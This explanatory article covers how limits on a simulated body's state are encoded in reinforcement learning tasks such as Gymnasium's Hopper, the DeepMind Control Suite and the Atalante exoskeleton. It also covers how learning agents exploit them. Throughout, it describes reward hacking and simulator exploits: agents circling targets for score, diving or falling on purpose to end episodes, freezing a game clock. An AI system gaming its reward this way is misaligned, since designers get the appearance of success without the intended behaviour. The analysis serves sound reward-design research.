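# State constraints in simulated continuous control, and how learning agents exploit them

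## How a limit on the state is written into a simulated task

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and reward. In continuous control, the agent moves a simulated body, such as a one-legged hopper or a four-legged robot, by choosing how much torque to apply at each joint. Researchers use these bodies to compare learning algorithms, and roboticists use them to train a controller before running it on a real machine.

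The designer of such a task usually wants the simulated body to meet certain conditions as it moves. For example, a walking robot should keep its torso off the ground. A condition like this on the body's state (its positions, angles and velocities) is called a state constraint. A person can tell what the condition is for, but the training program works only with numbers, so the designer has to turn the condition into something the program can compute. The designer can put it in several parts of the task, and this choice affects how an agent seeking reward can get around it.

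### The loop of state, action and reward

At each time step $t$, the agent receives an observation of the current state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$ using its policy $\pi$, the learned rule that maps observations to actions. A physics engine, the program that computes forces, contacts and motion in small time steps, then moves the body, and the task returns a reward $r_t$, which is a single number. Farama Foundation's *Hopper* documents a task in which an action consists of three torques, and the physics engine, MuJoCo, applies them for four engine steps of 0.002 seconds each before the agent chooses again.

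In mathematical terms, this arrangement is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a discount factor. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source library that much of the field uses to run such tasks. The library's two main functions are "reset", which puts the body in a starting state, and "step", which takes an action and returns the new observation and the reward.

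The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, or more often the discounted return

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t ,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. As Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite when the task has no natural end. A reward of 1 per step, forever, adds up to 100 if $\gamma = 0.99$. The value of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is the return it earns on average.

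An episode can end by termination or truncation, and the difference matters for limits on the state. Termination happens when the state meets some condition, such as a fall, and the agent can earn no more reward after it. Truncation happens when time runs out, even if the body is still walking well. Many algorithms learn from an estimate $\hat v(s)$ of the reward still to come from a state $s$. After an ordinary step or a truncation, the learning target is $r + \gamma \hat v(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. After a termination, the target is just $r$.

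Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the last lap ends in termination, the best agent can cross the line at a speed that would put the car in the wall a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. If it ends in truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

Older training code often got this wrong because the library's predecessor reported both endings with a single "done" signal. Pardo and colleagues showed that correcting the target at time-outs let an agent trained on Hopper episodes of only 200 steps hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

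Whether the end of an episode counts as termination or truncation is partly up to the designer. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a tutorial for Gymnasium, lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation. This would be a mistake for a designer who wants to keep the robot in bounds, because the learner would add in the estimated value of the state beyond the boundary, and the agent would face little or no penalty for crossing it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) lists the treatment of episode endings among the design factors that shape the final policy, and notes that researchers often overlook it or leave it undocumented.

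### One limit, five encodings

Take the wish "keep the torso between two heights". Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* contains a real instance, a range of 0.48 to 0.68 for ANYmal B, a four-legged robot. Let $h(s)$ be the height of the torso in metres, and define a margin

$$g(s) = \min\big(h(s) - 0.48,\; 0.68 - h(s)\big).$$

The margin is positive inside the range and negative outside it. A torso at 0.60 m has a margin of 0.08, and one at 0.47 m has a margin of −0.01. A designer can use $g$ in at least five ways.

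The simplest is to end the episode when the torso leaves the range:

$$\text{terminate at } t+1 \ \text{ if } \ g(s_{t+1}) < 0 .$$

Here, an agent that leaves the permitted interval receives no explicit penalty, but it loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. In the Gymnasium tasks, this interval is called the healthy range.

A designer can instead let the episode run and put the limit into the reward:

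$$r'_t = r_t + w \cdot \mathbf{1}[\,g(s_{t+1}) \ge 0\,].$$

The bracket equals 1 when the torso is in range and 0 otherwise, so the agent collects $w$ for each healthy step. Gymnasium's walking tasks use this kind of survival bonus alongside the termination rule. A penalty for the bad states has much the same effect. In both cases, the weight $w$ sets how much height counts relative to the task's other rewards. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) point out in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* that, whatever the weight, an agent that learns from penalties has to break the limit many times before it learns to stay within it.

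A third option keeps the limit out of the reward altogether and gives it an account of its own. Let the cost $c(s)$ be 1 when $g(s) < 0$ and 0 otherwise, and solve

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t)\Big] \le d .$$

This is a constrained Markov decision process, and $d$ is the budget. The budget has to be met only on average across episodes. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and $d = 25$. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode out of range meets the budget, but so does one that stays in range for 39 episodes and spends the whole of the fortieth out of range. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object to budgets for this reason and require the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero. A condition that must hold at every step is called a state-wise constraint.

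One way to pursue a state-wise constraint is to correct the action before it reaches the body. The agent proposes $a$, and a filter $\phi$ passes on the closest action that it expects to keep the torso in range:

$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{a'} \lVert a' - a \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat g(s,a') \ge 0 ,$$

where $\hat g(s,a')$ is a prediction of the margin one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues learn the prediction from logged data and make it linear in the action, so that a few arithmetic operations solve the problem, provided that no more than one constraint is active at a time. One step of foresight may not be enough, though. A torso at 0.50 m that is dropping fast is still in range, and yet there may be no torque that saves it. Oh and colleagues therefore define a perfect filter over a smaller set, the states from which some policy can stay within the limit forever. Their filter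 leaves an action alone if it keeps the body in that set and replaces it otherwise.

Finally, the limit can go into the physics. MuJoCo moves a body according to

$$M \dot v + b = \tau + J^{\top} f, \qquad f = 0 \ \text{ while } \ g > 0 .$$

On the left, $M$ is the body's inertia, $\dot v$ its joint accelerations and $b$ the gravitational and rotational forces. On the right, $\tau$ contains the torques the agent chose, and $f$ is the force that enforces constraints, which the matrix $J^{\top}$ translates into forces at the joints. Engines use this constraint force to enforce joint limits. *Rigid constraint model*, from the manual of another engine, Genesis World, explains that no constraint exists while the joint is inside its range, and that the engine adds one to push the joint back once the signed distance to the limit turns negative. For our torso, this would amount to an invisible floor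 and ceiling with some give. According to *Computation*, the mathematics chapter of MuJoCo's documentation, the engine models contacts as soft and handles joint limits as frictionless contacts, so a body can sink into a limit before the force turns it round.

Designers also mix these forms. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a violation multiplies the weight on all later reward by $\exp(-\lambda c)$, where $c$ is the size of the violation and $\lambda$ is a constant. The simulator keeps running, and a small violation counts as a slight chance that the episode has ended. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a budget with a filter. The controller tracks how much of the budget the episode has used and tests each action more strictly as less remains.

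### Reward hacking and simulator exploits

Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend and would reject. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a formal version. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is the reward the agent actually trains on. The two are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

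$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi') .$$

Some change of policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean three equally important rooms but is rewarded only for cleaning the attic. It will prefer cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, even though two clean rooms are worth more than one.

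They then prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two reward functions avoid this problem only if one of them is constant. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, so it applies to continuous torques by analogy at best. Still, it suggests that adjusting the weight on a height term will not make a reward impossible to game.

This result concerns whether a bad pair of policies exists, not whether training ends up at the bad one, so it is less alarming than it first appears. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this criticism, arguing that the hackability of a proxy does not determine whether the trained policy does well or badly. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tries to repair the definition by adding a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising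 the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy does. For a simulated robot, the natural base policy would be a plain, competent gait, though someone has to supply it.

A simulator exploit is behaviour that gains reward from an error in the simulated physics and would not work on a real body. Some writers classify this as reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), for instance, makes the exploitation of environment bugs one of its six categories. A separate name is useful because the reward function may not be at fault. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded a plane in the Atari game Riverraid for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock keeps running. It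 would make more sense to fix that bug than to rewrite the reward.

### Three ways a limit can fail

The first possible fault is a wrong quantity, where the program checks something other than what the designer had in mind. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game scored on average 20 percent higher than human players by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same three targets, because the score counted targets rather than progress round the course. The torso limit has the same weakness. Gymnasium checks the torso's vertical coordinate rather than its clearance above whatever lies beneath it, so a robot lying flat on a half-metre box could pass as healthy.

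A limit can also apply to the right quantity but carry too small a penalty, so that the agent gains more by leaving the allowed range than it loses. Pardo and colleagues trained a Hopper agent that could observe its remaining time, and it learned to dive forward and fall just before the episode ended, since the dive added distance and there was no later reward to lose. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a fall forfeits a discounted reward of 100 if the agent expects to continue indefinitely, but only about 9.6 if ten steps remain.

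The remaining possibility is that the simulator computes the state incorrectly. MuJoCo's documentation gives the example of an ellipsoid rolling on an inclined plane. The simulation quickly diverges under the engine's older Euler method of advancing time, because integrating gyroscopic forces explicitly can add energy to a spinning body. A reward for speed encourages an agent to find such motions.

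The five encodings differ in how vulnerable they are to these failures. If $g(s)$ measures the wrong quantity, all five fail because they all rely on it. Breaches that increase the agent's return are mainly a problem for termination, reward terms and budgets, which let the agent leave the range and take the consequences. A perfect filter or a perfectly rigid force would keep the agent within the range, but these methods depend more on correct physics. A filter is only as good as its predictions, and a limit enforced by a simulated force is part of the simulation, so the agent can probe it for errors.

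The three failures can look alike, since in each the designer sees a high return and a body doing something strange. A simple check is to replay the behaviour with a smaller time step, which improves the accuracy of all of MuJoCo's integrators. If the strange behaviour disappears, the cause is probably wrong physics. If it persists, the recorded values of $g(s)$ can help identify the cause. A margin that stayed positive throughout suggests a wrong quantity, and one that went negative while the return kept rising suggests a profitable breach. Persistence does not rule out wrong physics, however, because a logical bug like the stationary plane in Riverraid would survive any change of time step.

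## Hopper: ending the episode when the body leaves its height range

Hopper is one of the simplest walking tasks in Gymnasium, and its designers rely on termination to keep the body upright. The figure is two-dimensional, with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a single foot, and the agent must make it hop to the right. Each episode starts with the torso at 1.25 m and the body upright and nearly still, with every position and velocity shifted by a random amount of up to 0.005.

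The body counts as healthy while

$$h > 0.7, \qquad |\theta| < 0.2, \qquad |x_i| < 100 .$$

Here $h$ is the height of the torso in metres and $\theta$ is its angle from upright in radians, so the torso may tilt by about 11 degrees either way. Height has no upper bound. The $x_i$ are the remaining angles and velocities, and their limit is so loose that a body will probably exceed it only if the simulation has gone wrong. The observation clips velocities at 10 but the health check uses the unclipped values, so an agent approaching that limit could not observe how close it was.

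The reward for a step is

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{0.008} - 0.001\,\lVert a \rVert^2 .$$

The 1 is the survival bonus. The middle term is the distance moved divided by the length of a step, 0.008 seconds, which gives the forward speed in metres per second. The last term is a control cost that discourages large torques. It never exceeds 0.003, because each of the three torques lies between −1 and 1. An episode is truncated after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated time. The Farama Foundation lists a reward threshold of 3,800 for the task. A hopper that stays up for the whole episode gets 1,000 of that from the bonus and must average about 2.8 m/s to earn the rest.

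The Farama Foundation says a torso below 0.7 m usually means that the hopper has fallen, but the tilt limit will end the episode first in many falls. *2020 01 12 Mujoco* (2020), a web page of notes on these tasks, reproduces an older model file in which the centre of the torso starts 1.15 m above the ankle. If that body topples stiffly about the ankle, it reaches the tilt limit of 0.2 radians after the torso drops only about two centimetres. The height range therefore mostly limits how far the hopper can crouch, since the leg has to fold to less than half its length for an upright torso to reach 0.7 m.

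### The ranges for other bodies

Gymnasium's other walking tasks use the same rule with different numbers. Farama Foundation also suggests ranges for models of three real robots that users can load into the Ant and Humanoid tasks. The Walker2d row below comes from the older code in *2020 01 12 Mujoco*. The Ant row comes from *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, which adapts Gymnasium's version for MushroomRL, another reinforcement learning library. Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* documents the humanoid task.

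| Body | Healthy height (m) | Torso angle (rad) | Survival bonus | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one leg | above 0.7 | within 0.2 | 1 | Farama Foundation |
| Walker2d, two legs | 0.8 to 2.0 | within 1.0 | 1 | *2020 01 12 Mujoco* |
| Ant, four legs | 0.2 to 1.0 | no limit | 1 | MushroomRL |
| Humanoid | 1.0 to 2.0 | no limit | 5 | Farama Foundation |
| ANYmal B, four-legged robot | 0.48 to 0.68 | no limit | as Ant | Farama Foundation |
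| Go1, smaller four-legged robot | 0.195 to 0.75 | no limit | as Ant | Farama Foundation |
| OP3, small humanoid robot | 0.275 to 0.5 | no limit | as Humanoid | Farama Foundation |

The height ranges are looser and less systematic than they look. The humanoid starts at 1.4 m and can lean or twist freely as long as its torso stays between 1 and 2 m. Go1 is smaller than ANYmal B but has a higher maximum height, so it can jump or rear up in ways that would end an episode for the larger robot. The Farama Foundation advises users to base the range on the robot's height but gives no other rule. HalfCheetah, which is in the same collection, has no healthy range.

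### The price of a fall

Termination penalizes falling by cutting off all later reward. If $V(s')$ is the discounted return that the agent can expect from the next state $s'$, an agent that falls instead of reaching $s'$ loses $\gamma V(s')$. The designer doesn't set this penalty directly. It depends on the survival bonus, the discount factor, and how good the agent already is, so a hopper that can only stand loses much less by falling than one that can run.

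A comparison of two policies shows how this can go wrong (rewards exclude the tiny control cost). One policy stands still for the whole episode and earns 1 per step. The other throws the body forward at 2 m/s, earns 3 per step and leaves the healthy range after 50 steps. The numbers are invented, but the timing is plausible because a torso in free fall takes about 42 steps to drop from 1.25 m to 0.7 m.

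Without discounting, standing earns 1,000 and the dive earns 150. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are

$$G_{\text{stand}} = \frac{1 - 0.99^{1000}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 100, \qquad G_{\text{dive}} = 3 \cdot \frac{1 - 0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 118 ,$$

and the dive comes out ahead. The reason is that 50 steps last only 0.4 seconds, and yet with this discount factor they account for almost 40 percent of everything the standing policy earns. A slightly more patient agent would prefer to stand. The two policies tie at a $\gamma$ of about 0.992, and at 0.995 standing earns about 199 against 133 for the dive. The example doesn't depend on an exotic setting, either: MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper* uses 0.99 as the default for this task.

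The dive earns more than standing but less than hopping. A hopper that keeps moving at 2 m/s without falling earns about 300 after discounting, so falling at step 50 would forfeit about 180 of that. The dive is therefore mainly a danger during training, when the agent has learned to lunge but not yet to land. If small changes to the lunge all reduce the return, the agent can get stuck diving.

Raising the survival bonus makes this less likely. For a bonus $b$, a 50-step dive beats standing only if its speed $v$, in metres per second, satisfies

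$$v > b \cdot \frac{0.99^{50}}{1 - 0.99^{50}} \approx 1.53\, b .$$

A lunge at 1.6 m/s is enough with a bonus of 1, but with a bonus of 5 the body would have to travel at nearly 8 m/s.

But a large bonus also rewards the agent for standing still. The humanoid receives 5 for each step on which it is healthy and 1.25 for each metre per second of forward speed, so standing still earns 80 percent of what walking at 1 m/s would, before control and contact costs. Some practitioners remove the bonus instead. *ars-Hopper-v3 / config.yml*, araffin's settings file for a trained Hopper agent, applies an offset of −1 to it, so the agent has to move to earn any reward. The drawback is that even a slow forward dive now earns more than standing.

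### When falling at once is the best policy

The sign of the reward also matters. Suppose the designer replaces Hopper's survival bonus with a penalty of 1 per step, hoping to encourage speed. Standing for a full episode then gives a return of about −100 after discounting. If the hopper lets its leg collapse and leaves the height range after 42 steps, the return is about −34. Toppling past the tilt limit would give a higher return if it ended the episode sooner.

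More generally, if every step earns $-c$, an episode of $n$ steps has the return

$$G_n = -c\, \frac{1 - \gamma^n}{1 - \gamma} .$$

This gets worse as $n$ grows, so the best policy is to end the episode as soon as possible. Towers and colleagues explain that the usual formal treatment of termination moves the agent to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where the reward is always 0. Termination therefore lowers the return of an agent that would otherwise earn 3 per step, but raises it for one that would lose 1 per step.

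Subtracting a constant from the reward does this much damage because the agent can influence the length of the episode. If every episode lasted equally long, every policy would lose the same amount and the subtraction would do no harm. When the length can vary, the constant rewards the agent for surviving or for falling, depending on its sign. A hopper that could already travel at more than 1 m/s would still earn a positive reward after the subtraction, so it would have reason to stay up, but an untrained hopper would not.

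Duburcq, Schramm and colleagues (2022) describe this problem in *Reactive Stepping for Humanoid Robots using Reinforcement Learning*, where they train Atalante, a medical exoskeleton that supports a disabled person's legs and must balance when pushed. They argue that termination makes an agent cautious only if the reward is always positive. Otherwise, they write, "the agent tends to kill itself on purpose". They don't report an experiment with negative rewards, so this is a judgement from practice, though the arithmetic above supports it.

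Their remedy is to turn each error $c_i$, such as the distance between the feet and their intended positions, into a positive number:

$$r = \sum_i w_i \exp(-\kappa_i c_i^2),$$

where the $w_i$ are weights and each $\kappa_i$ sets how quickly the reward falls off as the error grows. They normalise the sum, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. Jiminy, the simulator they used, also declares a range of 0 to 1 for its general walking task. With a reward of this kind, a terrible step on which the robot stays up still pays no less than a fall.

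### What Atalante's termination conditions do

Duburcq and colleagues end the episode if the exoskeleton's pelvis drops to 0.3 m, rolls sideways by 0.4 radians or pitches outside the range from −0.25 to 0.7 radians. They chose these limits partly to avoid frightening the user and the people nearby. The policy doesn't observe pelvis height, because the real machine's sensors can't estimate it reliably. The simulator uses the height to end the episode, but the policy has to infer from joint positions, foot forces and pelvis tilt when the pelvis is getting too low.

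To protect the person and the machine, the episode also ends if the feet come within 2 cm of each other, a joint hits its mechanical stop too fast, the motors draw 3 kW, or the robot drifts too far over 20 seconds.

One termination condition concerns posture. The designers wanted the robot to stand normally until someone pushed it. They argue that rewarding normal posture would not achieve this, because an agent that expects a push can gain by standing braced all the time. Bracing loses a little reward but makes a fall less likely, and a fall would lose far more. This incentive comes partly from termination itself. The designers therefore end the episode if the joints do not come close to the reference pose at least once every four seconds. The robot can still make large movements to recover from a push, but it has to return to a normal stance soon afterwards.

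The same team trained another version that replaced the detailed reward with a reward of 1 for every step. It learned about as well as the full version for the first 25 million steps, then improved more slowly and ended slightly behind. Most of what the agent learned about balance could therefore come from the termination conditions alone. When the researchers removed the conditions meant for safety and for transfer to the real machine, training converged in about 30 million steps rather than 100 million, but they considered the resulting policy too dangerous to run on the machine.

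The full version worked on several real exoskeletons, with users and dummies of different masses, in tests that the team assessed qualitatively. Even so, Duburcq and colleagues say that the exoskeleton needs strict safety measures at run time. Termination makes the policy avoid the forbidden states during training, but nothing ends the episode when a real exoskeleton starts to fall. Ending an episode at the first violation also treats small and large violations alike, so later work on legged robots scales the penalty with the size of the violation.

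### The bonus on the last step

Until version 5 of Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks, the survival bonus had a bug. Farama Foundation describes it as a bonus paid on every step, even when the hopper was unhealthy. This sounds as if a fallen hopper could lie on the ground and collect rewards, but the code did something much narrower. MushroomRL preserves the old rule in its own version of the task:

$$\text{bonus} = (\text{healthy} \ \textbf{or} \ \text{terminate when unhealthy}) \times 1 .$$

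A hopper cannot keep earning the bonus after a fall, whether the "terminate when unhealthy" setting is on, as it is by default, or off. When the setting is on, the bracketed condition is always true, so the agent receives the bonus whatever the state of its body. But the episode ends on the first unhealthy step, so the agent can collect the bonus while unhealthy only once. When the setting is off, the condition is true only when the body is healthy, so an unhealthy agent receives no bonus.

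The odd rule was probably carried over from earlier code. *2020 01 12 Mujoco* reproduces a version of Walker2d that adds 1 to the reward on every step without any check, then ends the episode if the body is out of range. It also shows the "or" in the code for Hopper-v3, which made termination optional. According to Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, versions 2 and 3 train identically under default settings, which is consistent with the "or" being there to keep the old behaviour. However, Farama Foundation's description of Hopper-v4 didn't match that behaviour, because it called the bonus a reward for being healthy after the step.

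The surplus is 1 per fall for Hopper and 5 for Humanoid. A hopper that could have stood indefinitely loses 100 in discounted reward by falling, so the extra 1 hardly changes the incentive. The surplus could matter more early in training. If an untrained hopper falls after 20 steps, the surplus is about a twentieth of its total bonus, and it arrives on the step that the agent should learn to avoid.

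The Farama Foundation reports that the fix led to faster learning but doesn't say by how much. Comparing scores between versions 4 and 5 generally won't isolate the gain, because version 5 made other changes too. In Walker2d, it raised the right foot's friction from 0.9 to 1.9 to match the left. In Humanoid, it began to penalize large contact forces, which version 4 had failed to do. Hopper would be the best task for measuring the effect, since the bonus fix is the only listed change to its default reward or body.

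### Time limits that count as falls

The predicted loss of reward from falling also depends on whether the training code wrongly treats time-outs as terminations. If it does, the agent is trained to predict zero future reward for a hopper that is still healthy and upright when time runs out.

The size of the resulting error is easy to work out for a hopper that stands still, because it is in practically the same state on every step. Its true discounted value is 100 if it can stand indefinitely. Suppose that the agent cannot observe the time and that episodes last $T$ steps. On all but one of them, the learning target is $1 + 0.99\,V$. On the last, the faulty code sets it to 1. Averaging over the episode gives

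$$V = 1 + 0.99\Big(1 - \frac{1}{T}\Big)V .$$

With $T = 1000$, the estimate settles at about 91, and with $T = 200$, at about 67. In the shorter task, the estimated loss from falling is therefore about a third too small, although the body and its healthy range are the same. This helps to explain why correcting the target made such a difference for Pardo and colleagues, who trained on 200-step episodes. The problem affects more than one family of algorithms, since Towers and colleagues list policy-gradient methods such as PPO and value-based methods such as DQN among those that rely on estimates of future reward.

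### What the length of an episode gives away

Termination causes a different problem in imitation learning research, where the agent receives no reward from the task and has to learn what to do from an expert's demonstrations. If the episode ends whenever the body falls, the agent still gets some information about the goal from the task.

The developers of imitation, an open-source library of imitation learning algorithms, point out that in common test tasks an agent can succeed by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. In CartPole, for example, the agent must balance a pole on a cart, and the episode ends when the pole falls. Any constant positive reward will teach the agent to keep the pole up, without guidance from an expert, because the agent collects more reward the longer the episode lasts.

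Some algorithms accidentally give the agent a reason to survive. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D$ that behaviour came from the expert. The agent then earns more for behaviour that looks expert. One common choice of reward is $-\log(1 - D)$, which is positive for any $D$ between 0 and 1, so the agent gains by surviving even if the discriminator has learned nothing. Another choice, $\log D$, is always negative and gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. In a result by Kostrikov and colleagues (2021), cited by the developers of the imitation library, GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. The same effect was useful for the Atalante agent, which learned to balance from a reward of 1 per step.

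This makes comparisons between algorithms unreliable. One may beat another on Hopper because its reward is positive, not because it learns more from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a correction for the sign bias, but the developers of the imitation library object that it only lets all algorithms exploit the leak equally. They recommend running every episode for a fixed number of steps, and by default their library stops with an error if a user trains GAIL or certain related methods on episodes of varying length. The check doesn't apply to behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action in each state and so can't use an episode's length.

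Knowing when the episode ends gives away little of the solution if the termination condition is trivial and the task is hard, as with a robot hand that has to solve a Rubik's cube without dropping it. It gives away more in Hopper, because staying up is a large part of the task.

Fixed-length episodes also have a drawback, because an agent spends part of its training in states from which it can no longer do anything useful. They also make the height limit affect only the reward. If a user switches off termination in Hopper-v5, a fallen hopper loses the bonus of 1 per step but keeps its reward for forward speed, and it can earn the bonus again by getting up. A hopper that learned to slide along the ground at 1.5 m/s would then earn more than one that stood still.

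## DeepMind Control Suite: rewarding height without ending the episode

The DeepMind Control Suite is a collection of benchmark tasks that also runs on MuJoCo, but its episodes never end because of a fall, so only the reward gives the agent a reason to stand. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) describes a hopper, a walker and a humanoid with no terminal states and a reward between 0 and 1 on every step.

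The DeepMind Control Suite departed from earlier practice by rewarding height without ending the episode when the body falls. Its hopper and walker are based on bodies in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), where a fall brought a negative reward and ended the episode.

### A fall the agent can recover from

In principle, these tasks go on forever, but Tassa and colleagues stop them after 1,000 steps for evaluation, so the highest possible score is 1,000. The last step still has a discount factor of 1, which marks the ending as a truncation.

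Without termination, the reward lost in a fall depends on how long the body stays down. If the reward is 1 per step when upright and 0 when fallen, and $\gamma = 0.99$, a body that needs 50 steps to get up loses about 40 in discounted reward. It loses the full 100, as it would under termination, only if it never gets up. The agent therefore has a reason to learn to get up, and the hopper gets plenty of practice because it starts each episode in a random configuration.

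That practice uses up training time. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate example movements, ends episodes early partly to keep the data from the start of training from consisting mostly of a character struggling on the ground.

### The tolerance() function

The suite computes most of its height and speed terms with a function called tolerance(). It takes a measured quantity $x$ and an interval, called the bounds, and returns 1 if $x$ lies inside. With no margin, it returns 0 everywhere else, like a health check. With a margin $m$, the value falls smoothly outside the bounds and reaches a chosen number $v$, called the value at the margin, when $x$ is a distance $m$ from the nearest bound.

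The designer also picks the shape of the slope. If $d$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest bound, the Gaussian and linear versions are

$$\text{tol}_{\text{gauss}} = v^{(d/m)^2}, \qquad \text{tol}_{\text{lin}} = \max\big(0,\; 1 - d/m\big) \ \text{ for } v = 0 .$$

*dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool et al., 2020) plots an example with bounds of 0 and 1, a margin of 1 and a value of $v = 0.2$ at the margin. The Gaussian curve is flat at 1 from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$, then drops to 0.67 at $x = 1.5$, 0.2 at $x = 2$ and less than 0.002 at $x = 3$. It falls symmetrically below $x = 0$. The linear curve with $v = 0$ gives 0.5 at $x = 1.5$ and 0 from $x = 2$ onwards.

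The suite's source code applies the function to height as follows.

| Body | Height measured | Range for full reward | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | torso above foot | 0.6 to 2 m | none |
| Walker | torso above ground | 1.2 m or more | 0.6 m |
| Humanoid | head above ground | 1.4 m or more | 0.35 m |

ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, which adapts the original file for another simulator, contains the same humanoid values. The walker and humanoid use the default slope, a Gaussian that falls to 0.1 at the margin.

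The suite measures the height of the hopper's torso from its foot, so the height term depends on posture, and standing on a box would not help a crouched hopper. The reward has no term for tilt, whereas Gymnasium's Hopper ends the episode at 0.2 radians. A hopper in the suite can lean without penalty as long as its torso stays at least 0.6 m above its foot.

The humanoid's narrow margin creates a different problem. The height term is 0.1 when the head is at 1.05 m, but about two trillionths when it is at 0.2 m. A humanoid on the floor therefore gets almost no indication from the reward that it should raise its head. Some algorithms coped much better than others. Tassa and colleagues report that after 100 million steps on the task of standing up and staying up, D4PG scored an average of 946.5, DDPG 642.6 and A3C 6.0.

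### Products and averages

Every tolerance() term lies between 0 and 1, so a designer can either multiply the terms or average them and still get a reward in that range. The choice matters a great deal for a limit on the state. Let $h$ be the height term and $m$ the movement term. A body that moves perfectly but never stands has $m = 1$ and $h = 0$, so

$$h \times m = 0, \qquad \frac{h + m}{2} = 0.5 .$$

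Multiplying the posture and speed rewards, rather than averaging them, prevents the agent from using speed to make up for not standing, because speed earns no reward until the body is upright.

The humanoid's reward is the product of terms for height, uprightness, movement and low effort. The uprightness term falls linearly and reaches 0 only when the torso is upside down, so lying flat still scores about 0.53 on it. However, the height term is close to 0 in that position, which brings the whole reward close to 0. The effort term ranges only from 0.8 to 1, so using a lot of torque can reduce the reward by at most a fifth.

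The walker mixes the two methods. Its standing term is a weighted average, three parts height to one part uprightness, and the code multiplies this by a speed factor between 1/6 and 1. A walker lying flat scores half the maximum for uprightness and almost nothing for height. Because the two scores are averaged, sliding along at the target speed would still earn about 0.125 per step, but standing still earns 0.167 and walking properly earns 1.

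Multiplying reward terms also has a drawback, since several slightly imperfect terms produce a low reward. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* documents a reward with eight factors, five of which describe the gait. A body that scores 0.9 on all eight earns only 0.43, while an average would give 0.9. If one factor is near zero, improving any of the others barely changes the reward, which can leave an untrained agent with nothing to learn from.

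*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses both approaches in 27 tasks for simulated humanoid robots. Its walking task multiplies a standing term by a speed term. Its pole task, in which the robot must pass through a forest of thin poles, averages the two terms, so a robot that reached the target speed without standing could earn 0.5 per step if it hit no poles. Termination prevents the robot from doing this by sliding along the floor, because the episode ends if its pelvis drops below 0.6 m.

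### Height without a ceiling

The humanoid's height term has a lower bound but no upper one, so it is at its maximum whether the head is at 1.4 m or 3 m, even if the body is in mid-air. The standing task also rewards stillness, but it measures only horizontal velocity, so an upright humanoid could bounce on the spot without losing any reward for the vertical movement.

If an agent found a contact error that threw the body upwards at 10 m/s, the flight would last about two seconds, or 80 control steps. The agent could collect the full reward throughout if the body stayed upright and didn't drift. The height term wouldn't discourage this, but an agent that could already stand would have no incentive to do it, because standing also earns the maximum reward of 1. The designers cap the reward for the suite's running cheetah in the same way, so that it stops increasing once the cheetah reaches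 10 m/s.

The reward in Gymnasium's *Humanoid Standup* has no such cap. The humanoid starts on the ground and receives

$$r = \frac{z}{\Delta t} + 1 - \text{control cost} - \text{impact cost},$$

where $z$ is the height of its torso and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. The documentation calls the first term a reward for moving up, but it depends on the current height and not on the latest gain, so the agent collects it on every step for as long as the torso stays high. The task never terminates, and truncation comes after 1,000 steps.

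With the documented step of 0.05 seconds, each metre of height adds 20 to the reward per step. The same 10 m/s launch would raise the torso by an average of 3.4 m over the flight, adding an average of about 68 to the reward per step. The impact cost can't exceed 10 per step, so it would not offset this gain. The exploit is hypothetical, but the uncapped reward would encourage it if the physics allowed it.

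Rewarding height directly helps an agent that has only begun to get up. Raising the torso from 0.2 to 0.4 m doubles the height reward in Humanoid Standup, but a similar movement of the head in the suite's humanoid task adds almost no reward. A wider margin would give the suite's agent more guidance but would also increase the reward for crouching.
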